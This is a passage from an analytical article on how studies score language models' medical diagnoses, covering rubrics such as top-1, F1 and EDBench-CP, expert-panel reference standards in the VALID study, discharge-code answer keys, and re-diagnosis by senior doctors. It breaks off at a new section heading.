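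The order can also depend on rules for particular diseases. When a patient has dementia caused by Parkinson's disease, the CDC requires American coders to list Parkinson's first, even if the dementia led to the admission. AAPC's *ICD 10 Coding Alert* describes an overhaul of the rules American coders follow to select and order HIV codes. When such rules change, patients with the same illnesses could have different main conditions on file from one year to the next.

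These conventions matter most in studies that use hospital codes as the answer key. In VALID, pairs of specialists wrote the reference diagnoses, so the better reason to score primary and secondary diagnoses together is that doctors can agree on everything a patient has and still order the list differently.

### Scoring only the first diagnosis

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's first diagnosis matches the reference primary diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of primary care, used this measure for free-text answers. Physicians judged whether each language model's first diagnosis meant the same as the reference primary diagnosis. If it didn't, they also recorded whether it appeared in the reference differential, which distinguishes a plausible alternative from an answer that nobody had considered.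 Researchers have also used top-1 scoring for intensive care patients.

Top-1 scoring counts only a model's first diagnosis, so listing ten diseases doesn't improve its score. This works well when a patient has one main problem. For an inpatient with several, it ignores most of the answer, and the result depends on the convention used to order the reference list.

### The EDBench-CP rubric

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed scoring rule for EDBench-CP, a test in which models order examinations one at a time for emergency patients with chest pain. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a large de-identified database of patient records from one Boston hospital. A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 against the discharge diagnosis, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

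| Score | Requirement | Example of a discharge diagnosis and a submitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Names the cause of the chest pain as the primary diagnosis and covers the relevant secondary ones | Heart attack and a bloodstream infection; the answer gives the heart attack and coronary disease |
| 4 | Names the cause as primary, but covers the secondary diagnoses thinly or adds extra ones | Unstable angina with a re-narrowed stent; the answer gives unstable angina but omits the stent |
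| 3 | Names the cause only as a secondary diagnosis, or confuses two sub-types of the right disease | Heart attack; the answer gives heart failure first and mentions a heart attack in brackets after coronary disease |
| 2 | Gives a wrong primary diagnosis that would lead to similar emergency care | Inflamed rib cartilage; the answer gives non-cardiac chest pain of unknown cause |
| 1 | Gives a wrong primary diagnosis that would lead to different care, omits a time-critical diagnosis altogether, or gives no diagnosis | Heart attack; the answer gives inflammation of the heart muscle |

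The grader first has to work out which entry in the discharge diagnosis explains the chest pain. Discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV list every problem doctors managed during the admission, and some have several primary diagnoses. In the first example above, the patient had both a heart attack and *E. coli* in the blood. An emergency doctor had to find the cause of the chest pain, so an answer can score 5 without mentioning the infection.

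This step also stops a model from earning credit for the patient's other illnesses. Wu and colleagues tested simple word-matching measures on 400 answers graded by a physician. One answer repeated the patient's long-standing conditions but missed a clot in the lungs. Although it contained 75% of the significant words in the discharge diagnosis, the physician gave it 1 out of 5.

A swapped answer, which lists the right primary diagnosis second, scores 3 and counts as wrong. Wu and colleagues do not count it as a "dangerous miss", which requires a score of 1 or 2 and a patient with a time-critical condition such as a heart attack or a lung clot. They therefore treat it as a less serious error than leaving the right diagnosis out.

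Swapped answers are also among the hardest to grade consistently. Of the 55 answers that the physician scored 3, the language model scored only 9 the same, 29 lower and 17 higher. Of the same 400 answers, the physician marked 58.5% correct, and the language model marked 46.0% correct with an earlier rubric and 54.8% with the final one. Wu and colleagues explain that accuracy depends on where a grader draws the line between 3 and 4. The dangerous-miss rate varied by only 2.2 percentage points.

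### One patient, four answers

An invented 48-year-old woman arrives with fever and breathlessness. Two specialists review her record and give pneumonia as the primary diagnosis, with heart failure and HIV as secondary diagnoses. Four models each give a different answer:

- **Exact:** pneumonia first, then heart failure and HIV.
- **Swapped:** heart failure first, then pneumonia and HIV.
- **Primary only:** pneumonia.
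- **Over-long:** pneumonia first, then heart failure, HIV, tuberculosis, a lung clot, lung cancer, kidney failure and anaemia. The patient has none of the last five.

The table applies the three rules, with breathlessness replacing chest pain in the EDBench-CP rubric. Bassett and colleagues define VALID's diagnosis grade only as agreement with the specialists' combined list, so the VALID marks for the last two answers are estimates.

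| Answer | VALID diagnosis grade | Top-1 | EDBench-CP rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 | Correct | 5, correct |
| Swapped | 5 | Wrong | 3, wrong |
| Primary only | 2 or 3 | Correct | 4, correct |
| Over-long | 4 or 5 | Correct | 4, correct |

VALID's rule and top-1 scoring differ most on the swapped answer and the primary-only answer. VALID's rule gives the swapped answer a perfect score and the primary-only answer a poor one. Top-1 scoring marks the swapped answer wrong and scores the primary-only answer as highly as the exact one, although the model missed HIV. That omission is serious because untreated HIV leaves a patient open to infections that ordinary antibiotics do not cure.

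EDBench-CP scores the exact answer differently from the two incomplete or padded ones, but this difference disappears when researchers report only the percentage correct. That percentage measures how often a model found the reason for the visit, while the average score also reflects how well it covered the other diagnoses.

Neither VALID's definition of the diagnosis grade nor top-1 scoring penalizes false additions. Bassett and colleagues mention a penalty for extra conditions only for the differential. The graders may still have taken marks off for extra diagnoses, but a model that lists every plausible disease could score well on diagnosis. A doctor acting on that list might start months of unnecessary tuberculosis treatment or give blood thinners for a clot that does not exist.

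*EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis in emergency departments, uses a rule that does penalise padding. A language model pairs each diagnosis in the answer with at most one in the reference list and counts the pairs. Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses that have a match, and recall is the share of the reference diagnoses that have one. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × matched pairs ÷ (diagnoses in the answer + diagnoses in the reference)

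The exact and swapped answers both have an F1 of 1. The primary-only answer has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.50. The over-long answer has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 3 ÷ (8 + 3) = 0.55. These two F1 values are close even though the primary-only answer misses two of the three diagnoses and the over-long answer lists five wrong ones, so it is more useful to report precision and recall separately. Top-1 accuracy, precision and recall together would distinguish all four answers.

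Another option is to let a patient have more than one main diagnosis. *Lung-R1* (2026), a study of lung disease, scores answers from 0 to 5 and gives a 5 only if they include all the main diagnoses. An answer that gets the main diagnoses basically right but omits secondary ones scores 4. If the specialists marked both pneumonia and heart failure as main diagnoses, the swapped answer would score 5 and an answer that missed only HIV would score 4. This keeps the advantage of merging without weighting every condition equally, but the specialists would have to decide which diagnoses are main.

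The scoring rule also affects how the models compare with ward doctors. A ward doctor who writes only "pneumonia" for this patient gets full marks under top-1 scoring but scores 2 or 3 under VALID's rule. Bassett and colleagues report no top-1 scores, which would have shown how much of the models' lead comes from giving fuller lists.

### When the order changes treatment

The order of the diagnoses matters most when two conditions could explain the same symptom but need conflicting treatment. For example, both pneumonia and heart failure can make a patient breathless. If severe pneumonia has lowered her blood pressure, doctors usually give fluids as well as antibiotics. If heart failure is the main cause, they usually give drugs that remove fluid, and extra fluid could make her breathing worse. A doctor who relied on an answer that swapped the primary and secondary diagnoses might choose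 the wrong treatment in the first hours.

The order of the diagnoses matters much less by the end of the stay. The patient has been treated for both conditions, and a discharge list that names both will prompt the right follow-up in either order. In VALID, models named the final diagnoses from finished records, so scoring primary and secondary diagnoses together is a reasonable way to test whether they can interpret a whole admission. It is less suited to predicting how they would perform in an emergency department, where doctors may act on the first suggestion.

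A case from VALID shows that the order of diagnoses can matter even when one is obviously more urgent. The patient suddenly became weak on the right side and had trouble speaking. The specialists gave a stroke from a blocked artery as the primary diagnosis, and high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats as the secondary ones. VALID would have given the same diagnosis grade to a model that put high blood pressure first and the stroke second. Most doctors would still have treated the stroke first, but someone who took blood pressure as the main problem might have lowered it quickly, which can reduce the blood supply to the damaged part of the brain. Doctors often leave moderately high blood pressure alone in the first day after such a stroke.

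*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sensibly recommends counting the order of a differential when the evidence available at that point supports a clinical priority. A model should not lose marks only because the disease that doctors later confirmed was not first on its list.

VALID's separate safety grade could catch a harmful swap, but it would probably miss many of them. According to Rouillard and colleagues, the jury received the primary and secondary diagnoses as one combined list, so it would notice a swap mainly from the model's explanation, for example if the model attributed the breathlessness to heart failure. A swap by a ward doctor, who gave no explanation, would be even harder to notice.

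The safety grade also has limited power to lower the total. Suppose the jury noticed the swap and gave the lowest possible safety grade, but 5 for both the diagnosis and the differential:

S3 = 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

This score is slightly above the study's best average, GPT-5.1's 3.35, but it would go to an answer that the jury thought could kill the patient. Such a combination is unlikely because the jury's diagnosis and safety grades usually rose and fell together.

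### How closely two diagnoses must match

Every scoring rule must also define when two diagnoses count as the same. Some researchers have used ICD-10 codes for this. The first three characters of a code give its category, and any further characters add detail. For example, I63 covers strokes from a blocked artery, and I63.9 is used when nothing more specific is known about the stroke. ICD-10 also groups categories into chapters, mostly by body system or type of disease.

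Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, gave 104 difficult published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital to Google Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4. They asked each model for five possible diagnoses and converted all the diagnoses to codes. The models included the right category in 28% to 32% of cases, and the right chapter, which is a looser match, in 65% to 71%, more than twice as often.

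Both levels produce odd results. In one case the final diagnosis was an aggressive lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, coded C83.30. Bard's list included unspecified lymphoma, C85.9, which did not count as a match because it is in a different category. By chapter, even Bard's suggestion of liver cancer matched, because almost all cancers share a chapter. Scoring the invented patient would raise a similar problem. If a model mistook her pneumonia for tuberculosis, an understandable error, its answer would match her secondary diagnosis of HIV by chapter but not her pneumonia, which is in the chapter on respiratory disease.

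*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* describes H-DDx, a scoring method that gives partial credit according to how closely two diagnoses are related in ICD-10. This avoids a single cut-off, but near misses earn credit only where ICD-10 places related diseases close together.

VALID's jury compared written answers rather than simply matching the ICD-10 codes attached to the diagnoses. In the published stroke case, the specialists identified the blocked artery as the left middle cerebral artery because the patient's arm was weaker than the leg and speech was affected. The model identified the type of stroke, but its explanation used the general code I63.9 and did not name the artery. The specialists still gave it 5. Strict matching of complete codes could have counted the answer as wrong, because the American version of ICD-10 has separate codes for strokes in that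 artery.

In another VALID case, it did matter that the jury did not know the patient's age. A model diagnosed a stroke in a younger patient, and the specialists gave the answer a safety grade of 1 or 2 because younger patients need different management, including a closer search for causes such as a tear in a neck artery or a clotting disorder. ICD-10 codes do not distinguish strokes by age, and at least one of the jury's three models gave a safety grade at least three points higher than the specialists did. Rouillard and colleagues suggest adding age and other demographic details to the jury's instructions.

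## Two specialists in agreement as the reference standard

Any scoring rule used in VALID compares answers with lists that pairs of specialists wrote, so the scores are only as good as the specialists' judgement.

### How the VALID panels worked

Each panel had two senior specialists, both in internal medicine for adult patients or both in paediatrics for children. They handled a case in four steps:

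1. Each specialist read the record alone, on a platform that showed the notes, laboratory results, radiology reports and scans.
2. The two met and agreed on the primary and secondary diagnoses, the differential at admission, and a written explanation.
3. They looked at the ward's diagnoses and recorded whether they agreed, yes or no.
4. They read one model's answer, picked at random, and graded it from 1 to 5 on the four scales.

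In 30 cases they also graded the ward's answer. Bassett and colleagues thank 33 physicians for serving on the panels, including one of the study's two senior authors. The 300 cases needed 600 individual readings, or about 18 per physician.

The specialists agreed with the ward's diagnosis in 163 cases and rejected it in 137, but the team had deliberately included many disputed cases in the sample. Each verdict was yes or no, so a missed anaemia counted the same as a missed stroke, and the totals give little idea of how serious the disagreements were. More usefully, Rouillard and colleagues found that the specialists rejected the ward's diagnosis more often when the models' answers conflicted with it more sharply. The specialists gave each verdict before they read a model's answer for that case, so that answer cannot have swayed them. The most likely explanation is that the models and specialists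 noticed many of the same ward errors. But some records are ambiguous, and anyone who reads them afresh has a good chance of disagreeing with the ward.

### What the order of the steps prevents

Because the specialists settled on a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, that answer could not influence the reference standard and cause incorporation bias. The risk is probably larger with a language model than with a blood test, because the model gives an explanation supported by facts from the record. A specialist who read the explanation first could check those facts, find them correct and stop looking. Reading the record alone before the meeting has a similar benefit, because each specialist arrives with an opinion.

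Neither VALID paper reports whether the platform locked the agreed diagnosis before it displayed the other answers. If it did not, a pair who saw in the model's explanation a result they had overlooked could have changed their diagnosis.

The specialists still saw the ward's opinion in the treating doctors' notes. A pair who relied on it would agree with the ward too often, which would raise the ward's score. The models' scores could rise too, since the models read the same notes.

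The sequence does not correct errors in the record itself. If a radiologist's report missed a small bleed, the specialists and a model could both miss it, and the model would get full marks. Rouillard and colleagues describe two cases in which the specialists noted problems with the CT or MRI reports that affected their diagnoses. Two readers also don't catch every mistake. In another case, the specialists gave a model a low safety grade for leaving out tuberculosis, which the model had listed.

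Both specialists also knew how the admission had turned out, so the order of the steps gave no protection against hindsight bias.

### How VALID compares with earlier panel studies

Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies, published up to May 2012, in which at least two experts set the reference diagnosis. The table compares VALID with these studies. The totals differ from row to row because many studies left out details.

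| Choice | The 81 earlier studies | VALID |
|---|---|---|
| Panel size | Two members in 29 of 63, three in 18, never more than nine | Two |
| Expertise | More than one field in 37 of 61 | One field per panel |
| Material | Written summaries in 79 of 81, original data such as scans in nine | The full record, including scans |
| Blinding | Panel did not see some results in 32 of 53; in 23 of these, the missing result was the test under study | Panel saw the ward diagnosis and model answer after making its own diagnosis |
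| Later follow-up of the patient | 21 of 79 | None after discharge |
| Decision | Joint decision in 51, combined individual opinions in 17 | Joint decision after individual reading |
| Rule for settling disagreements | Reported in 29 of 81 | Not reported |
| Figure for how well experts or panels agreed | Reported in 17 of 81 | None for the diagnoses |

Panels most often have two members, but Bertens and colleagues consider three or fewer low because researchers turn to panels when the diagnosis is unclear. They also found that 67 of the 81 studies left out at least one detail that another team would need to repeat the procedure. Bassett and colleagues describe their procedure more fully than most, but they do not report how often the two specialists disagreed before they met or what happened when they could not agree.

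VALID's panels had a harder job than most panels in earlier studies. Those studies mostly asked whether one condition was present. Only seven asked a panel about more than one disease, and none of the seven covered more than eight. VALID's specialists had to name everything wrong with the patient. A third of the patients had a disease of the brain or nervous system, but the panels did not have to include a neurologist.

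Bertens and colleagues recommend that the same people judge every patient or, if that is impractical, that one member or one kind of expertise stay constant. VALID kept the specialty constant but spread the work over many doctors. One pair may list every mild abnormality while another lists only what needed treatment. A model that gives long lists would then score better against the first pair's diagnoses, even if both pairs judged similar patients.

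### What discussion does to agreement

Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, measured the effect of discussion among experts. They gave the files of 11 patients from a Dutch memory clinic to three doctors with backgrounds in neurology, geriatrics and psychiatry. Working alone on a web form, each doctor judged how severe the memory problem was (complaints only, mild impairment or dementia), what caused it, and whether the patient would decline over two years. The form then showed what had happened in those two years, and the doctors answered again. They could not change their earlier answers. Afterwards they met with a facilitator to discuss every case on which they had differed.

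| | First-visit information, before meeting | After meeting | With two-year follow-up, before meeting | After meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed on severity | 55% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| All three agreed on cause | 82% | 100% | 64% | 91% |
| All three agreed on course | 73% | 73% | 36% | 91% |
| Average agreement | 70% | 91% | 52% | 94% |
| Average confidence | 76% | 76% | 85% | 85% |

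With the follow-up information, agreement rose from 52% to 94% after an average of less than nine minutes of discussion per disputed case, but the doctors were no more confident than before. If the discussions had brought out decisive facts, confidence would probably have risen too. Some of the doctors may plausibly have given way without being much surer of the answer, though this interpretation is tentative because the study had only three doctors and 11 patients.

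Extra evidence made the doctors more confident individually (85% against 76%) but less likely to agree. Most of the drop in agreement came from the question about the patient's course, where they had to decide how much worse a patient must get to count as declining. Doctors can quickly settle such a definition in a meeting. VALID's pairs would have faced the same sort of problem whenever they decided whether a slightly low blood count belonged on the list.

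One of the three doctors thought the members contributed unequally to the discussion, and Handels and colleagues suspect this was because one member had limited experience. They recommend at least three years of experience. They also recommend excluding doctors who have treated the patients, because one expert recognised a case. The VALID papers do not report whether any panellist had treated a patient under review.

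A simple calculation shows how much depends on who wins the argument. Suppose that each specialist is right in 80% of cases, that their errors are independent, and that the question has only two possible answers. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. In the other 32% they disagree, and the outcome depends on how often the one who is right prevails:

pair's accuracy = 0.64 + 0.32 × (share of disagreements won by the specialist who is right)

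If the right specialist wins half of the disagreements, the pair is right 80% of the time, the same as one specialist alone. If the right specialist wins three quarters, the pair reaches 88%. Three specialists who vote without discussion reach 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. A pair matches them only if the right specialist wins four disagreements in five. Real specialists share training and read the same file, so their errors overlap and both pairs and trios gain less.

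### Votes, dissent and second panels

When two people agree after a discussion, the written result doesn't show whether they agreed from the start or one persuaded the other. Having three people answer separately keeps a record of any disagreement. Oved, Cohen and colleagues (2015) used this method to evaluate a blood test in *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*. Several of them worked for MeMed Diagnostics, which makes kits for the test. Three doctors reviewed each patient's file, including the course of the illness over the next 30 days, and labelled the case bacterial, viral, no infection or indeterminate without knowing the others' choices or the blood test result. The label chosen by at least two doctors became the diagnosis.

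The panels gave a firm diagnosis for 765 patients and left 98 (about 11%) as indeterminate. All three doctors agreed on 527 of the 653 patients labelled bacterial or viral, and one doctor dissented on the other 126 (19%). When Oved and colleagues recalculated the test's accuracy on the unanimous cases alone, sensitivity rose from 87% to 88% and specificity from 90% to 92%, so the dissents had little effect on the result. Both calculations exclude the 98 indeterminate patients, which probably makes the test look better than it is, because doctors need the most help with patients like these.

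VALID has no equivalent of "indeterminate". Bassett and colleagues report an agreed reference diagnosis for all 300 cases but no rating of how sure the specialists were, so they could not check whether the models did better when the specialists were certain.

Voting is harder with a full list of diagnoses than with four labels, but researchers could count votes condition by condition. If three specialists all list pneumonia and heart failure, two list kidney injury and one lists anaemia, the reference would contain the first three conditions and note that one specialist left out kidney injury. Handels and colleagues cite earlier dementia research that found majority voting about as accurate as forced consensus, and no difference in accuracy between a trainee panel and an expert panel. If this held for general medicine, three junior specialists might be a better use of money than two senior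 ones.

Even when three experts vote, the diagnosis may depend on who sits on the panel. To check this, researchers need a separate panel to diagnose the same patients. Smith, Takwoingi and colleagues (2018) did this in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the passage that connects the middle ear with the back of the nose. They split six international experts into two panels of three and divided 116 patients between them, assigning 20 of the patients to both panels. The experts first worked alone, then discussed the cases they disagreed on, and voted if they still could not agree. They saw the results of only one of the tests under study.

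The two panels gave the same diagnosis for 15 of the 20 shared patients, or 75%. With only three possible diagnoses, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 44%, as implied by the reported kappa of 0.55. Because there were so few patients, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.21 to 0.89, or from poor to excellent agreement. Smith and colleagues had set rules for conflicts in advance. A diagnosis that the experts had reached independently took priority over one that needed discussion, and a consensus took priority over a 2–1 vote. When neither rule applied, they recorded the case as indeterminate, which happened twice.

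Two panels can also agree because they share a habit. Smith and colleagues found that the experts' diagnoses were related to patients' reported symptoms but had little relation to most tests of whether the tube opened. They built a statistical model that estimates who has the disorder from the pattern of all the test results, without treating any one of them as correct. Without the panels' opinion, the model classed about 32% of patients as having a blocked tube, while the panels had classed 49% that way. The disagreement shows that another panel of similar experts would be a weak check on a belief that the whole specialty holds. It does not show which side was right, because the model relied mostly on tests of tube opening and so was bound to favour them.

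Agreement between panels is also a benchmark for a model's score. If two specialist panels give the same diagnosis in 75% of cases, a model that matches one of them in 75% is doing as well as the other panel. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36 out of 5 for diagnosis in VALID, but nobody knows what an independent pair of specialists would have scored on the same 300 cases. The nearest evidence is from the senior doctors who re-diagnosed 20 of them, all chosen because they were disputed.

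*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka et al., 2026) tested ten models on three simulated psychiatric interviews, with 100 symptoms to rate in each. Three senior psychiatrists set the reference ratings by reviewing the videos separately and then discussing them until they were unanimous, which took about three hours per video. A panel was needed because any two of the 108 practising clinicians in the study gave the same rating only 65.4% of the time on average. All three panellists had contributed to the manual that defines the symptoms and train other people to use it, so their consensus is a good guide to what the manual means. It is weaker evidence that the best model, with 72% of ratings correct, judged patients better than the average clinician, with 68%.

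Some researchers let the panel see the tests under study. Taylor, Mallett and colleagues (2014), in *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, planned to compare MRI and ultrasound for finding inflammation in the small bowel. Their panels would read both scans along with everything that happened to the patient over six months. Each panel would include a radiologist from another hospital and record its confidence in each test, so that the team could estimate the incorporation bias. They accepted this bias because a panel without the scans might get more diagnoses wrong.

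VALID's team had less reason to make that compromise. A scan adds facts about the patient, whereas a model only interprets facts already in the record, so the panel loses no evidence if it doesn't see the model's answer. The model's answer might still point to something the specialists overlooked. Bertens and colleagues describe a remedy, used in two of their 81 studies, in which the panel makes one diagnosis without the test result and another after seeing it, and the researchers keep both. VALID's specialists already read a model's answer after making their own diagnosis, so the team would only have had to ask whether they wanted to change their diagnosis.

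### Thirty answers graded again

In VALID, a second set of human panels re-scored 30 of the 300 model answers, picked at random. The specialists on these panels had not worked on those cases and did not see the patients' records. They read the model's answer and the first panel's diagnosis and explanation, then graded the answer on the same four scales.

| Grade | Spearman correlation with the first panels (95% interval) | Weighted kappa (95% interval) |
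|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.67) | 0.41 (0.09 to 0.66) |
| Differential | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.49) | 0.15 (−0.20 to 0.50) |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.31 (−0.11 to 0.61) | 0.31 (−0.04 to 0.59) |
| Patient safety | 0.29 (−0.09 to 0.59) | 0.32 (−0.03 to 0.63) |

These figures are low, and only the interval for the diagnosis grade excludes zero. Across the four scales, the two sets of panels gave the same mark in 30% to 37% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if two graders picked marks evenly at random. The kappas weight each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two marks.

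Rouillard and colleagues had the re-score panels work without the record to put them in the same position as the LLM jury, and the jury agreed with the first panels better than the re-score panels did. The exercise is a fair comparison of the jury with human graders, but it gives almost no information about whether two panels would reach the same diagnosis. The re-score panels were given the first panel's diagnosis and had to treat it as correct, so a pair who would have diagnosed something quite different had no way to record it.

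The low agreement is not strong evidence against the first panels either. They had just studied the whole record and knew the patient's age, test results and treatment, whereas the re-score panels had only two short texts to compare. Some of the gap between their marks must come from that difference, and some from the loosely defined middle grades of the 1-to-5 scale.

To test directly how often two pairs of specialists agree, a second pair could have diagnosed 100 cases from the full record. At the team's estimate of $40 per case, this would have cost about $4,000, though specialists' time may have been harder to find than the money. If the pairs had agreed in 75% of those cases, the 95% interval would have run from about 67% to 83%. With 30 cases, it would have run from about 60% to 90%.

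### Discharge codes as the answer key

The cheapest reference standard is the diagnosis already in the chart. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), who work for the London company Rhazes AI, used the billing codes of 1,000 randomly chosen admissions in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, as the answer key. They list 21 models in their methods, though their stated aim mentions 18. None is newer than June 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The method is still of interest because the answer key cost nothing, while a specialist panel for 1,000 cases would cost about $40,000 at VALID's rate.

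The 1,000 admissions had about 14,400 diagnosis codes. Each tested model read up to 1,000 words of data per patient and listed possible diagnoses. Another language model then checked each code and dropped it if nobody could have inferred the diagnosis from the data supplied. It counted each remaining code as a hit if the tested model had named the diagnosis, or a related disease that the data could not distinguish from it, and as a miss otherwise. The hit rate is the tested model's recall on the remaining codes.

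Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 97.4%, but several choices raised that number. Many codes were impossible to infer because the data left out the patient's history, physical examination and electrocardiograms, so dropping them was reasonable. But a language model decided which codes to drop, and it may judge a diagnosis "not inferable" for the same reasons that the model under test missed it. One of the prompts also asked for as many potential diagnoses as possible, and the scoring did not penalize wrong ones, so the over-long answer from the invented pneumonia case would score 100%.

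Sarvari and Al-fagih chose not to count false positives because a billing record does not list every condition a patient has, so a diagnosis missing from the codes may still be correct. Instead, they limited the length of the answers and asked for reasons. Their argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also means that billing codes are limited as an answer key. The codes can confirm that a model found a condition but cannot establish that it made one up, while a panel that reads the record can do both.

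The large sample gives a narrow 95% interval, from 97.0% to 97.8%, but the choice of grader mattered more than the interval suggests. GPT-4.1 took first place when GPT-4 Turbo replaced it as the grader.

Discharge diagnoses have a deeper problem when the aim is to compare models with doctors, because the treating doctors wrote them. Those doctors score 100% by definition, and a model that corrects one of their errors loses a mark. Even if specialists rejected discharge diagnoses only half as often in an ordinary sample as they did in VALID, the diagnoses would be an unreliable standard for any model that had become better than the treating doctors. Discharge diagnoses are more suitable for questions that don't compare models with those doctors, such as whether a new version of a model recovers more of the documented conditions than the old one. Wu and colleagues' test of chest-pain diagnosis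 also relied on discharge diagnoses, and it compared models with one another.

Researchers can use MIMIC-IV after completing a training course and signing an agreement, so other teams can check a result and run new models on the same patients. But this access also means that some records, or texts based on them, may have ended up in a model's training data. Sarvari and Al-fagih used services that kept the records out of future training, but the models could already have been exposed to them. The access rules make leakage less likely than with published case reports, though outsiders cannot rule it out. VALID avoids this problem by using private records, but readers have to trust the panels' diagnoses.

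A study could save specialist time by using the chart as the default reference standard and a panel for disputed cases. In 22 of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the whole panel assessed only some of the patients, usually the difficult ones. VALID chose its Discordant cases in a similar way. This design misses every patient for whom the ward and the models made the same mistake, because no disagreement flags the case for review. The specialists reviewed VALID's 139 Balanced cases whether or not anyone disagreed, so these are the only part of the study in which they could catch such errors at their natural rate.

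## Twenty disputed cases sent to senior doctors

VALID treated the specialist pair's diagnosis as correct in all 300 reviewed cases, even when every model gave a different answer. The team sent 20 of these disputed cases to its two most senior panels, one in internal medicine and one in paediatrics, which re-diagnosed ten each. Their diagnoses replaced the pair's as the reference standard, and the LLM jury graded the models, the ward and the pair against them.

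### How the team picked the 20 cases

For each of the 300 cases, Bassett and colleagues calculated the average and variance of the ten models' scores against the expert panel. They took the tie-breaker cases from those where both were low, meaning that nearly all the models had done badly. Either the models shared a blind spot, perhaps about illness in poorer countries, or the panel had made a mistake.

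Low variance in the scores does not prove that the models agreed with one another. If the panel diagnosed tuberculosis while five models answered lung cancer and five answered a fungal infection, all ten would get about the same low score. The senior doctors would have no single "model answer" to prefer. Bassett and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 cases were like this.

The senior doctors could see both the panel's diagnosis and the models' diagnoses, because their job was to settle the disagreement. The ordinary panels had committed to a diagnosis before reading any model's answer. Bassett and colleagues do not report that the senior panels did the same, or that the study hid from them which answers came from models.

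The team probably picked the 20 cases, like the Discordant ones, using answers from models that could not read the radiology reports. The published scores come from the rerun with readable reports, so the models in effect got a second attempt at the disputed cases that the panel did not get.

### Scores against the senior diagnoses

The table gives the raw S3 scores on the 20 cases, with each score's change from the 300-case average. The last column gives the share of 1,000 bootstrap draws in which the model's average beat the expert panel's.

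| Source of diagnosis | S3 against senior panels | Change from 300 cases | Probability of beating the expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.29 | −0.06 | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.22 | 0.00 | 97.4% |
| o3 | 3.09 | −0.10 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.03 | −0.16 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | +0.05 | 87.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.96 | −0.21 | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.95 | −0.29 | 86.4% |
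| o4-mini | 2.79 | −0.09 | 74.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.60 | −0.27 | 45.6% |
| Expert panel | 2.57 | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 2.48 | −0.45 | 39.8% |
| Ward | 2.25 | −0.25 | 15.0% |

Nine of the ten models scored above the expert panel, although Bassett and colleagues write "7 of the 10" in one place. The result for the ninth, Claude 4.1 Opus, is doubtful. Its average is 0.03 points higher than the panel's, but its probability of beating the panel is below half, perhaps because the bootstrap compared the two only on the cases that Claude answered.

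The published intervals around these scores look too narrow. Bassett and colleagues give 95% intervals of 3.01 to 3.61 for GPT-5.1 and 2.33 to 2.79 for the panel. If these were 95% intervals, GPT-5.1 would beat the panel in well over 99% of draws, not the published 97.6%. Treating them as 68% intervals gives about 97% for GPT-5.1 and 14% for the ward, close to the published figures. The true 95% intervals are therefore probably about twice as wide, roughly 2.7 to 3.9 for GPT-5.1 and 2.1 to 3.0 for the panel, and they overlap.

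In their August 2026 journal submission, Bassett and colleagues restate the result for a "predefined" ensemble, which combines the answers of the top three models. It beat the expert panel with 97% bootstrap probability. Fixing the three models in advance addresses the objection that the best of ten will look good partly by luck. But the sample is no larger, and the bootstrap probability still depends on the senior doctors' diagnoses being correct.

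### Why the panel may have been wrong

Bassett and colleagues conclude that, if the senior doctors were right, the panel was wrong about many of the answers that VALID counted as model failures, including some graded as dangerous. Scoring models against one panel would then understate their accuracy most on the hardest cases, where the panel is least reliable.

Apart from these 20 cases, arithmetic shows that errors in the reference diagnoses can make a model look much less accurate than it is. A model that gives the correct diagnosis is marked wrong whenever the reference is wrong. Suppose a panel errs in 10% of cases, a model errs in 5%, and the errors are independent. Only the panel is wrong in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases, and only the model is wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The model therefore appears to be wrong in 14% of cases, nearly three times its true error rate, and the panel's mistakes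 account for about two-thirds of those apparent errors. That share would be higher for a better model.

Errors by the panels are also plausible because only two people read each file, some files had hundreds of images, and there was no third member to catch a mistake both readers made. The best models, by contrast, scored about as well against the senior doctors on these 20 cases as they had against the ordinary panels on all 300.

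That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the team chose the cases in which the models had scored worst against the first panel. Almost any new reference standard would have raised the models' scores on those cases. The first panel's scores could only fall, since it would have scored close to 5 against its own diagnoses. The useful evidence is the gap between the models' and the panel's scores under the senior doctors' standard, and its size depends on how those doctors reached their decisions.

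### The same method in laboratory medicine

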